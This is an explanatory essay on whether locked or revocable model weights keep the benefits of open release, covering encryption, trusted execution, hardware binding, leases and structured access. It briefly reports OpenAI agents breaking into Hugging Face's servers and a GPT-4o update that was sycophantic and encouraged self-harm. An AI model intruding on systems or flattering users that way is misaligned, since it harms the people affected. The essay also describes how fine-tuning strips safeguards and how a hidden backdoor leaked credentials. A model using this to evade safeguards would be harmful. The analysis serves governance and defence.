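# Whether Locked or Revocable Model Weights Keep Any Benefits of Open Release

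## What open release permits and what a lock removes

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, meaning that people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) and never hold a copy. Others publish the weights, which is called an open-weight release. From then on, anyone can download the model and run it on a machine that the developer does not own and cannot see.

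Engineers have recently proposed something in between, called locked weights. The recipient gets the model on its own machine, in a protected form that it can run but cannot read or freely change. Some designs, called revocable weights, also let the developer withdraw permission or decline to renew it, after which the model stops working. Much of the demand is commercial. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes AI laboratories whose customers want frontier models on their own infrastructure, and once the weights leave the laboratory's data centre, the laboratory has no technical way to enforce the contract.

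The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges release options in seven steps, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may take without restriction. People usually call the first four steps closed and the last three open. (Most published models include only the weights, so "open-weight" describes them more accurately than "open source".) None of the steps fits a model stored on the user's own disk in a form the user cannot open. Such a release could count as a reduced kind of open release or as structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled interaction that limits use, modification and copying.

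### Five permissions

Bengio and colleagues write that anyone can download, study, modify, share and use published weights on their own computers or cloud accounts, and that nobody can recall them afterwards. Open release therefore gives people five permissions, each with its own defenders: to inspect the weights, modify them, run the model privately and offline, keep it, and share it.

Inspection matters most to auditors and scientists. Users of a hosted model have black-box access, meaning they see only its inputs and outputs, while people with the weights on their own disk have white-box access and can also examine the internal computations. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call weights essential for several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety. IBM, a vendor, gives a hypothetical example in *A new way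 of debugging open-weight models*: a bank's assistant recommends a rival's product one time in a hundred, and a tool that reads the model's internals traces the error to particular connections and corrects it. However, weights do not reveal the training data, and without it a researcher cannot compare a model's biases with those of its sources or check whether test questions had leaked into training.

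Modification mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or skills at far less cost than training a new one. Bengio and colleagues mention versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Modification also includes quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less computing power. Kapoor and colleagues also see a political benefit. The developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who use or adapt an open model can decide differently.

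The case for running a model on one's own hardware is confidentiality. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points to healthcare and finance, where an organisation may be unable to send its data to a model developer. But an organisation that is permitted to run a model may not be able to afford the hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight of NVIDIA's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity.

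Permission to keep the model is important. Solaiman and colleagues note that a local copy stays the same version and depends on nobody outside, while a hosted model can change without notice and its provider can block a user at any time. Science needs this stability because nobody can reproduce a result obtained on a model that the developer has since retired. States and institutions also need it for sovereignty, the ability to use AI without another party being able to see, steer or stop that use. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way an AI can really be the user's property.

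Finally, sharing weights saves others the cost of training a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that computing for the Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, which recipients do not have to pay again. They also expect wide access to the weights to increase competition among the firms that build on them. A group that has adapted a model to its language can also pass the adapted version on.

### Why the risks come along

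Kapoor and colleagues describe the same kind of release through five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- broader access to the model;
- greater customizability;
- the ability to adapt and run the model locally;
- the developer's inability to rescind access;
- the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use.

A developer that wants to rescind a release can work with download sites to stop further distribution. But existing copies keep working, and users can share them over peer-to-peer networks. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over such a network.

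One could read this list as an argument for locks. Kapoor and colleagues credit the first three properties by name when they explain the benefits of open models, and they report that technologists and policymakers worry in particular about the last two. A lock that restored only the developer's power to rescind access and monitor use would then seem to remove the harm and keep the benefits.

The division does not hold up, because the same properties bring both benefits and risks. Customizability does both, since fine-tuning a model on a new language and fine-tuning away its refusal to help with a weapon are the same operation on different data. Bengio and colleagues write that malicious users remove safeguards "by the same mechanism" that serves everyone else. Because the developer cannot monitor use, users have privacy, and NTIA treats the two as a single consequence of release. Kapoor and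 colleagues themselves say that reproducible science needs continuing access to specific models, which a developer could end if it were able to rescind them.

Freedom from a provider's restrictions can help both defenders and attackers, as two recent incidents show. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts how the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company first tried leading closed models, but their guardrails wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack, so it switched to open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open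 models. When triggered, the altered model leaked a project's credentials.

A lock therefore takes away a permission from everybody who had it. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how large the risks are, which is less settled than either side tends to suggest. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis of added risk incomplete in six. When they wrote in February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software vulnerabilities. By 2026, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. The case for some kind of lock has probably become stronger since the 2024 paper, but a lock would still remove the same permissions.

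### Four kinds of lock

The simplest lock is encryption with a licence check. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) encrypts the weights and stores the conditions of use in the same file. The developer can post this file publicly because it is useless without a key. When a user opens it, the loading program checks the conditions, fetches the key and decrypts the weights. The key may be stored on the user's machine or by a remote service, and whoever can grant, renew or refuse it is the key holder. The design needs no special hardware, but this makes it weak against customers, because the decrypted weights end up in the memory of a computer the customer controls. Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary who has the file but not the key, whereas a customer has both.

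A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, is meant to close that gap. Before the key holder releases a key, the protected area must supply attestation, cryptographic evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider builds all the software inside the protected area and disables logins, and any relevant change to that software blocks release of the keys until the provider approves it. The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, follows the same pattern and lets the model's builder revoke access later. OPAQUE concedes that physical attacks on such chips are real, and a signature can be valid even if an attacker has already extracted the signing key.

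Other designs tie the weights to particular hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford and Saravanan (2024) tried making a model incompatible with quantization and making its operation depend on traits of the chip, such as how many clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. They aim only to make a copied model inconvenient to use without the right hardware or a major reworking of the model.

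The last kind splits the model between user and server. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies an arrangement in which the user's machine runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the much larger remainder. The server never receives the user's text itself, though the intermediate results may reveal some of it. *SLIP* (2024) divides a model between a trusted and an untrusted party, who compute each answer together by exchanging messages. In both cases the user holds only part of the model and cannot produce an answer with it alone, and this kind is the closest of the four to hosted access.

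### Locking without revoking, and the reverse

A lock controls what the recipient can read and change, while revocation controls how long the model runs and who can stop it. A design can have one without the other, though discussions tend to conflate them.

A model can be locked but irrevocable. For example, a hospital might buy a model sealed in a trusted execution environment and receive a permanent key on its own machine. Its staff cannot study the weights, and they can fine-tune the model only if the sealed software allows it. But they can keep using the same version offline for as long as the hardware lasts, even if the developer goes bankrupt.

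If a university downloads ordinary, readable weights under a revocable licence and the developer terminates it, the file works exactly as before. The termination may not even have legal force. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and that courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, which lack the human authorship it requires. Licence restrictions also have a poor record. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, whose limits on who could use the weights failed in March 2023. NTIA thinks legal demands are more likely to work against large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Terminating a licence therefore mainly affects recipients with a legal department. The university would probably stop using the model but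 a criminal would not, which is close to the opposite of what a safety measure should do.

Some proposals try to combine independence with owner control. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distributed model that is independent of its creator, for the sake of privacy and consistent service, but that needs the owner's authorisation for every use and gives degraded answers without it. The user would send the owner a cryptographic stand-in for each input, so the input might well stay private. But the model would not be independent, because an owner who must approve each query can refuse the next one. A lease, which lets a locked model run for a period before its permission needs renewal, falls between approval for every query and a permanent key.

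The table shows which of the five permissions each arrangement allows when it works as its designers intend, without successful attacks. "Depends" means that locks of the same kind can differ on that permission.

| Permission | Hosted access | Encrypted, with licence check | Sealed in trusted execution environment | Tied to hardware | Split between user and server | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
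| Inspect | No | Depends: on whether the user can reach the decrypted weights | No | Depends: on whether the weights are also encrypted | The user's part only | Yes |
| Modify | Depends: on whether the provider offers fine-tuning | Depends: on the tools the licence allows | Depends: on whether the approved software can fine-tune | Depends: some changes break the lock | Depends: on what the server's owner allows | Yes |
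| Run privately and offline | No | Private; offline depends on where the key is | Depends: on what the sealed software sends out and where the key is | Yes, on that hardware | No: every answer needs the server | Yes |
| Keep | No | Depends: on whether the key expires | Depends: on whether the key expires | Yes, while the hardware lasts | No | Yes |
| Share | No | The file, without the key | The file, without the key | Depends: on whether the lock fits one machine or a whole type | No | Yes |

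## The argument that locked weights are a form of structured access

The argument that locked weights are a form of structured access relies on a theory that predates most of the locks. Shevlane (2022) set out the theory in *Structured Access*, with services in mind like OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that approved users could reach only through a website or an API. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The developer limits harmful use and stops people from escaping those limits by modifying the system or building their own version.

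### Lending the tool without the information

Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for the limits on who may use a system, for what purpose, when and how. Some are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want people to diagnose illnesses with its language model could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients.

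Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer control its use by limiting what it learns or by vetting users. If the developer also releases the training code and data, a user can retrain the model until it learns what was left out, or repeat the whole training run with different settings. A person who passed vetting can give the system to someone who did not. Shevlane therefore adds modification and reproduction controls to protect the use controls.

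This argument depends on a distinction between software as information and software as a tool. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and share, but on a suitable computer it is also a tool that can write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can hand over the information, or it can let people use the tool within limits, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Shevlane thinks that withholding some of the information is a poor way to prevent misuse, because the knowledge needed for good applications is also enough for bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text. Users could generate no text with the release alone, but anyone who found substitute code online could use the chatbot in full.

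Structured access does not require the tool to stay on the developer's premises. Shevlane compares AI with DNA synthesis. Laboratories that print DNA to order need to screen the orders, and some people want manufacturers to build locks into the printing machines. He treats both as ways of adding structure between a person and a dangerous capability, although in the second case the customer has the machine.

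He also discusses AI models on users' own hardware directly. The developer can build safeguards into the software, send it only to selected people, and require a licence key. If the key has a time limit, the developer can later withdraw access. To prevent modification, he lists three techniques from the research literature:

- training the model so that it performs well only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store;
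- training a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and releasing that one, which hides the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune;
- adding extra weights that make no difference to performance until somebody alters them, at which point the model stops working properly.

Ordinary anti-piracy methods also apply, such as embedding the software in hardware that users cannot easily access. Self-driving cars already work this way, and a developer might accept the extra work because a car cannot count on an internet connection.

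Still, Shevlane calls structured access on local machines an "uphill struggle" and thinks the cloud suits it better. He expects licence keys and time limits to be less secure than their equivalents on a server. In the cloud, the developer can also change the protections as it learns about new misuse, and it can monitor what people do, which it cannot do directly on a user's machine. The security concern partly reflects the technology available when he was writing. *CryptoTensors* and the Weight Custody Manifest came years later, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) counts NVIDIA's H100 as the first graphics processor with confidential computing, the hardware protection on which many current locks rely. Better hardware does not help the developer monitor use, though, and some buyers want locked weights precisely because the developer cannot watch what they do.

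### The argument and its definition

Someone who wants to class locked weights with hosted services could argue as follows:

1. Structured access means that people can use a model but cannot modify or copy it.
2. Locked weights let people use a model but not modify or copy it.
3. The lock holds.
4. Therefore locked weights are a form of structured access, wherever the file sits.

The definition in this argument leaves out half of Shevlane's theory. It mentions limits on modification and copying but not on use, and Shevlane wanted the first two only for the sake of controlling use. Suppose a company seals its model so that rivals cannot steal it, and sells the sealed file to anyone for any purpose. Customers cannot modify or copy the model, so the lock protects the company's property, but nothing restricts harmful use. Many real locks serve more than one purpose, and Zhu and colleagues designed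 theirs for models that developers cannot publish for "privacy, commercial, or regulatory" reasons. A locked model should therefore count as structured access only if it also has some limit on use. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a key that works only for approved customers already controls who uses the model, and most models come with trained refusals that a lock would preserve.

In another respect, the definition is too strict. Shevlane expected hosted services to let users fine-tune models remotely, with the developer vetting the changes, and to let outside researchers run interpretability tools on a model they could not copy. He objects only to changes that the developer has not authorised. A more faithful definition would be use within limits that the user cannot remove.

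Some locks allow authorised modification. Most earlier schemes treated the locked weights as fixed, so later fine-tuning weakened the lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that selects a small set of influential weights, uses them as the key, and confines every authorised update to them. Users with the current key get the updated model's full accuracy, while others remain locked out. Extending the method to large language models is still future work. AdaLoc contradicts the claim that locked weights never permit modification, unless that claim is limited to modification without permission.

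AdaLoc also shows that a lock's classification depends on who has the key. If a hospital holds the key to its own copy and only thieves lack it, the hospital can use and adapt the model largely as it wants, and the lock is a security measure. If the developer keeps the key and decides which updates to permit, the same lock is a form of structured access. An outside body could also hold the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt a model's weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt them. Researchers could train and test their models on such chips, but to use the weights elsewhere they would need a key from an oversight body, perhaps a national regulator or a treaty organisation. The developer itself would then be under structured access. Shevlane allows for such an arrangement, writing that other actors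 could take over decisions about access or that governments could regulate those decisions.

### Use that the developer cannot see

A harder objection is that a locked download gives the developer less control than hosting does. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer that hosts a model can, after release, monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They write that the developer loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. They have readable weights in mind, and a locked download falls somewhere between those and hosted access. The table shows roughly where a sealed model falls if it needs periodic renewal and if it has a permanent key.

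| What the developer can do | Hosted access | Sealed, with periodic renewal | Sealed, offline, permanent key | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See what people ask | Yes | Only if the sealed software reports it | No | No |
| Cap the number of queries | Yes | If the sealed software counts them | If the sealed software counts them | No |
| Improve the safeguards later | Yes | At renewal | No | Only in new copies |
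| Cut off one user | Yes | At renewal | No | No |
| Stop users removing safeguards | Largely | While the lock holds | While the lock holds | No |
| Stop users passing on a working copy | Yes | While the lock holds | While the lock holds | No |

A sealed offline model therefore keeps the modification and reproduction controls but loses most of the procedural use controls. For example, OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged social media uses, such as writing posts, case by case. Nobody can make case-by-case judgments for a sealed model, so any rule has to be built into the software before delivery and depend on something the software can detect.

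*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more ambitious lock that has the same limit. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out and can enforce rules. A developer could authorise its model for particular devices, with the safeguards attached, and users would get private access to a model they could not extract. But if someone uses these devices to search a computer system for vulnerabilities, the hardware cannot determine whether that person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The paper would leave such distinctions partly to intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. A hosted provider cannot observe intent directly either, but it has the customer's identity and history, and it can suspend an account while it asks the customer about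 the work.

Whether this disqualifies locked weights depends on how structured access is defined. Shevlane's own definition is the better guide to his term. It requires only a controlled interaction and protection against circumvention, and he explicitly extends it to software that the developer cannot monitor. In Toh and Jain's narrower summary of Shevlane, the point of a controlled interface is that the developer can hold users to its rules, monitor what they do and withdraw their access. A sealed offline model is not structured access by that standard, because the developer can neither monitor its users nor withdraw their access. The summary is still useful as a warning that a government or company may well assume structured access includes monitoring.

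Periodic renewal restores some of the developer's lost control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update about every three months or stop working. The developer could then improve safeguards over time, as it could with a model hosted in the cloud. But this control comes from revocation rather than from the lock, and it makes the user dependent on renewals, which a permanent key would avoid.

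### If the lock fails

The argument also assumes that the lock holds, and there are formal reasons to doubt that any lock could do so absolutely. They come from the group that proposed OML, the scheme in which an owner approves every use of a model that runs on other people's machines. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, define the goal precisely. Let $M$ be the original model and $M_{oml}$ the version that people can download. For an input $x$, the owner uses a secret key $k$ to issue a permission token

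$$p_x = \sigma(h(x), k),$$

where $h(x)$ is a stand-in for the input, such as a cryptographic hash, and $\sigma$ is the procedure that generates tokens. The user then runs the downloaded model on $x$ and $p_x$ together. With a valid token, use is authorised and the answer must be very close to the original's:

$$d(M_{oml}(x, p_x), M(x)) \leq \epsilon_{utility},$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two answers are. With an invalid token $p'_x$, use is unauthorised and the answer must be bad enough to be useless:

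$$d(M_{oml}(x, p'_x), M(x)) > \epsilon_{robust},$$

with $\epsilon_{robust}$ larger than $\epsilon_{utility}$.

Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the whole downloaded file and obtain some authorised answers. The attacker wins by building a separate model that matches the original without needing tokens, or by forging a token for a new input. The permission has to be built into the model's computation so that nobody can remove it and keep the model working. If the file only checked the token before running the model, anyone who could read the file could delete the check.

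Cheng and colleagues report three theoretical results about the scheme's protection in their slides. Perfect protection is impossible against an attacker who controls the file and can get unlimited authorised answers, because those answers contain enough information to reconstruct what the model does. A strong enough method of hiding a program's workings, if one existed, could prevent any attacker with realistic computing power from getting good answers without permission. Learning theory limits how many authorised answers an owner can safely allow, depending on the model's complexity and how accurate a copy the attacker wants. They conclude that "absolute guarantees are unattainable" and that owners must rely on computational difficulty, economics and a limit on queries.

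The impossibility result matters most for the most private kind of lock, a permanent sealed copy. A hosted provider can limit queries at its server, but a sealed copy will answer them for as long as the hardware runs, unless its software counts and limits them. The result rules out a guarantee that a model cannot be reconstructed from its answers, although reconstructing a large model might cost more than training a comparable one, and the copy might be worse.

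Fully homomorphic encryption, the strongest existing protection, allows computation on encrypted weights without decrypting them, but it is impractical. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it takes about a thousand times as much computation as usual. Other methods need less computation, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that existing schemes for secure release offer only informal guarantees. They propose formal ones. The weakest is that no efficient attacker can recover the original weights. A more demanding one is that nobody can get the same answers with less computation than the released version requires, which matters because some schemes deliberately slow down the public copy. Another is that the release reveals so little that an attacker could not tell which of two original models it came from. Yang and colleagues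 examined one prominent scheme and found that it did not meet even the weakest standard.

Hardware protection is more practical for large models, and the disagreement here is mostly about which attackers it must stop. A lock could stop a curious hospital employee but be too weak to stop an intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that trusted execution environments offer some security but were not built to withstand sustained attack by states and other highly capable adversaries. It recommends a new "secure weight module" that would hold the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of hardware, because a physical chip, unlike a file, gives governments something to verify and intervene in. But it calls for hardware checks alongside software safeguards and institutional oversight,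 arguing that no single tool is enough.

Once someone extracts locked weights, the release becomes an ordinary open one, at least for anybody who gets a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI restored an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the updated one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, and a developer could not recall extracted weights either. A thief can also steal the weights of a hosted model, but has to break into the developer's systems first. With locked weights, every customer already has a copy on site, and only one of them has to succeed in extracting it.

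If a customer broke the lock, the benefits of openness would spread unevenly. People willing to use a stolen copy could study and adapt the model, while the staff of a hospital that honours its contract still could not. This is the best reason to say that locked weights are structured access only as long as no customer has broken the lock.

### Other names for the same thing

Cheng and colleagues would reject the comparison with hosted services. They call their models "open-access" and, in their slides, distinguish this from "open-weight". Anyone may download the file and run it locally, as with a compiled program whose source code stays secret. The owner cannot alter a copy after publication, so users know they have the version the owner released. They can also fine-tune it with the owner's approval.

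These are real differences from hosted access, but the label "open access" describes only how the file is distributed. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, the file is useless without a token, which the owner can refuse. That is a use control in Shevlane's sense, and a stronger one than the licence keys he discussed, because the owner can apply it to each query. OML in its ideal form is thus both open to download and a clear case of structured access. In academic publishing, "open access" means that anyone can read a paper free of charge, so the term overstates the openness of a file that works only when its owner agrees. The wording may partly reflect the scheme's commercial origin, since OML began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues respond to the worry about arbitrary refusal by proposing that a smart contract, a program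 that runs on a blockchain, could make the authorisation rules public and auditable, although users would still need permission.

The first practical version, OML 1.0, drops the requirement for advance permission. The recipient, usually a firm that will run the model as a service, agrees to the terms, deposits collateral and receives readable weights. The owner has trained secret pairs of questions and answers into each copy as fingerprints. If the service gives one of these answers without having logged the query, the owner can prove a violation and take the collateral. Cheng and colleagues embedded 24,576 such pairs in a Llama model with eight billion weights and report no loss of performance on standard tests. But they concede that nobody can take back access once the recipient has the weights. OML 1.0 penalizes breach of contract but leaves the model unlocked, so unlike the ideal version,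 it does not meet the test for structured access.

Casper and colleagues discuss three such hybrids: splitting a model between the user's device and a server, locking it to particular hardware, and releasing it in encrypted form while the developer keeps the sole ability to encrypt the inputs. They write that none of these is an "open-weight" release "in the traditional sense", because users cannot independently run the full model. They present the hybrids only as possible intermediate stages before a full open release, and question whether all of them are practical. Split models add a delay to every exchange with the server, hardware locking requires specialised secure equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford, and homomorphic encryption currently works only on models with tens of millions of weights, which are tiny by present standards.

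The reason Casper and colleagues give fits some of these designs better than others. The user cannot produce an answer alone with a split model, or when the developer must encrypt each input. But a model locked to the user's own machine, with a permanent key and no connection to the developer, does run independently on that machine. Their conclusion still seems right, because the user cannot read the weights, change them freely or pass on a working copy, and those permissions are a large part of what people mean by open weights.

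Other writers use different names. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists encrypting a model's parameters, so that authorised users need a key to modify it, among the safeguards for open-weight releases, though it describes such methods as early-stage. Zhu and colleagues call the models distributed in their encrypted format "closed-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight models as ones that users can download and run on their own computers, which, read literally, would include a sealed file. A developer could therefore call the same locked model open-access, closed-weight or open-weight with safeguards, and cite a published source for each. A buyer learns more by asking which of the five permissions comes with the model.

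### Hard cases

A sealed model with no expiry tests whether structured access needs a continuing relationship. Petrie and colleagues imagine a leading developer placing its model on devices that another state controls, which would give that state "irrevocable private black box access". According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, the company Taalas makes chips that carry one model's weights permanently in their transistors. In either case, the developer may have no further say after delivery. Shevlane's definition still covers a permanently sealed model if the safeguards are sealed in with it, just as it covers a DNA printer that leaves the factory with a lock. However, the developer cannot fix those safeguards after delivery, so any mistake it discovers later stays in every copy.

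Limiting a download to approved users gives the developer less control than locking the weights does, though it looks like more. The developer checks applicants, may have them sign an agreement, and then sends them ordinary readable weights, so it knows who received the first copies but has little control after that. Shevlane lists selective distribution among the procedural controls available for local software. But he does not count GPT-2, which OpenAI first released only in smaller versions, as structured access, partly because nothing stopped users from modifying it. The same objection applies to gated downloads, and so does his point that recipients can easily pass information on. Meta's LLaMA 1 had restrictions of this kind, and they failed. Toh and Jain sensibly treat gated downloads as a separate category, alongside hosted access and open weights.

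The most awkward case is a model with publicly readable weights that its developer trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. Shevlane includes a technique of this type among his modification controls. In practice the resistance is weak. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better for some subjects, and some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps. Even so, an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

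If such a defence became perfect, a developer could post the weights on a public website and still satisfy Shevlane's definition, provided nobody could reuse parts of the model in another one. Every copy of the file would carry the same limits on use. People could inspect, keep and share the model but not use it for forbidden purposes, so structured access does not strictly require that the weights be unreadable. With the defences available now, though, a release of this kind is an open-weight release that is slightly harder for attackers to misuse.

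## Private and offline use, and how revocation limits it

Private use is the easiest of the five permissions to preserve when weights are locked. A model can answer a prompt only if the prompt and the weights are in the same place, so customers of a hosted service must send their prompts to the provider. A locked download runs on the customer's own hardware, so the developer can hide the weights from the customer without receiving the customer's data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It treats keeping the data secret and keeping the model secret as independent goals, so a system can meet either or both.

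Offline use is more fragile than private use because the developer may also want to be able to withdraw permission, not because the weights are locked.

### What still leaves the machine

Some buyers of hosted services want the privacy that a local copy would give them. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses to let it keep their conversations with its Fable 5 model for 30 days. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use the model, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, refused to expose its private test questions to it. Anthropic has since said it will soften the rule. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, but it still receives the data. Someone running a local copy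 need not send the developer any data, and a court cannot order the developer to preserve logs it never had.

Running a sealed model on the customer's own machine keeps its use private only if the software does not report on that use. Developers have a safety reason to want reports, since some cyberattacks become visible only across many requests. Under Anthropic's new plan, business customers would store 30 days of conversations on their own servers or with a cloud provider they choose, and automated software from Anthropic would search them for misuse. OpenAI is testing a system that would send the company only a "narrowly defined safety signal", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both plans concern hosted models, but a developer could put the same kind of scanner inside a sealed download. The customer's conversations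 would then stay on its machine, but the developer would receive the scanner's judgment of them. A bank that mainly fears leaks might accept this, but a law firm might not, especially since neither company had disclosed what its software would count as unsafe.

Billing can also require reports. Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells Google's Gemini model on private servers, offers a price per user, a price per token (a word or piece of a word) and a flat price per machine, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Only the price per token requires a count of what people type, and that count need not reveal much. Microsoft sells offline AI software that writes its usage records to the customer's own disk, and the sample record contains a meter name and a quantity but no text from users. Reports can also be sent on paper. Google Cloud's *Google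 Distributed Cloud Hosted Service Specific Terms* required a written account of software use and reserved a right to audit the customer.

The licence check must also reveal little. In NVIDIA's design, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so the key holder learns which hardware and software started, and when, but nothing about the prompts. Daily renewal would also show which days the machine was running. A scheme like OML, in which the owner approves every query, would reveal how many questions the customer asks and when. Sending a cryptographic hash in place of each question hides the question only if it is hard to guess, because the owner can hash likely questions and look for a match.

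The customer also needs to verify all this, which the lock makes harder. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it handles data as promised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the data owner audit how its data moves through the sealed software. Without such an audit, they write, the owner must trust the model's developer. NVIDIA would let the customer control which inputs enter, where outputs go and what operational data anyone may log. A cruder safeguard is probably more convincing. A hospital can block all outgoing traffic except the licence message, and insist that the message is short and in a format its staff can read. This is unnecessary if the machine has no network connection.

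### The cost in speed

Sealed execution is slower than ordinary execution, but apparently not by much on recent hardware. NVIDIA, which sells the processors, tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, at 8-bit precision on its HGX B300 servers. It ran the model in a virtual machine with and without confidential computing, at loads from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Length of prompt and answer | Loss of throughput per processor | Extra time per token |
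|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 1.6% to 8.1% |
| 8,192 and 1,024 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 3.7% |

(NVIDIA prints the changes in both columns with a minus sign. The table reads those for time per token as slowdowns, since NVIDIA calls them overhead.)

The loss comes from encrypting data that passes between the main processor and the graphics processors, and from a delay each time the main processor hands over work. Small tasks therefore slow down proportionally more. NVIDIA describes performance as "nearly identical (up to 98%)", but its worst result was 92.5%. The test covers one model, with software that engineers had tuned for confidential computing. Both runs used a virtual machine, so the figures leave out any slowdown from the virtual machine itself. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements, but its results table has no figures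 for it. Even so, a buyer who cares about privacy is unlikely to refuse a sealed model over a loss of this size.

### Leases and the delay before revocation

An isolated machine cannot receive notice that its permission has ended, so the developer can stop it only by arranging the stop in advance, as a lease does. A lease works only if the sealed software has a clock that the customer cannot turn back.

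Suppose each renewal sets the remaining time to $L$ days, and the machine renews every $r$ days. If the developer withdraws permission at a random moment, the last renewal was between 0 and $r$ days ago, with every value equally likely. The model therefore keeps running for between $L - r$ and $L$ days, and on average for

$$L - \frac{r}{2}.$$

A machine that renews only at expiry has $r = L$, so the average delay is $L/2$. With daily renewal, $r = 1$, so the delay is always close to the full lease and averages $L - \frac{1}{2}$ days.

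| Lease | Renewal | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Daily | 0 days | 0.5 days | 1 day |
| 30 days | At expiry | 0 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | Daily | 29 days | 29.5 days | 30 days |
| 365 days | At expiry | 0 days | 182.5 days | 365 days |
| 365 days | Daily | 364 days | 364.5 days | 365 days |

The same figures apply to an innocent customer whose connection fails at a random moment. A hospital with a 30-day lease that renews only at expiry might lose its network with an hour left. If it renews daily, it can count on at least 29 days of offline use. Frequent renewal therefore makes the model more dependable for the customer but does not speed up revocation. No setting of $L$ and $r$ gives the customer a guaranteed month offline and the developer a guaranteed stop within a week, because a withdrawal has no effect for as long as the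 model can run without contact.

The averages for renewal at expiry probably understate how long a customer could keep using the model after the developer withdraws permission. They are based on withdrawal at a random time, but if the system allowed early renewal, a customer planning something forbidden could renew just beforehand and have the full $L$ days.

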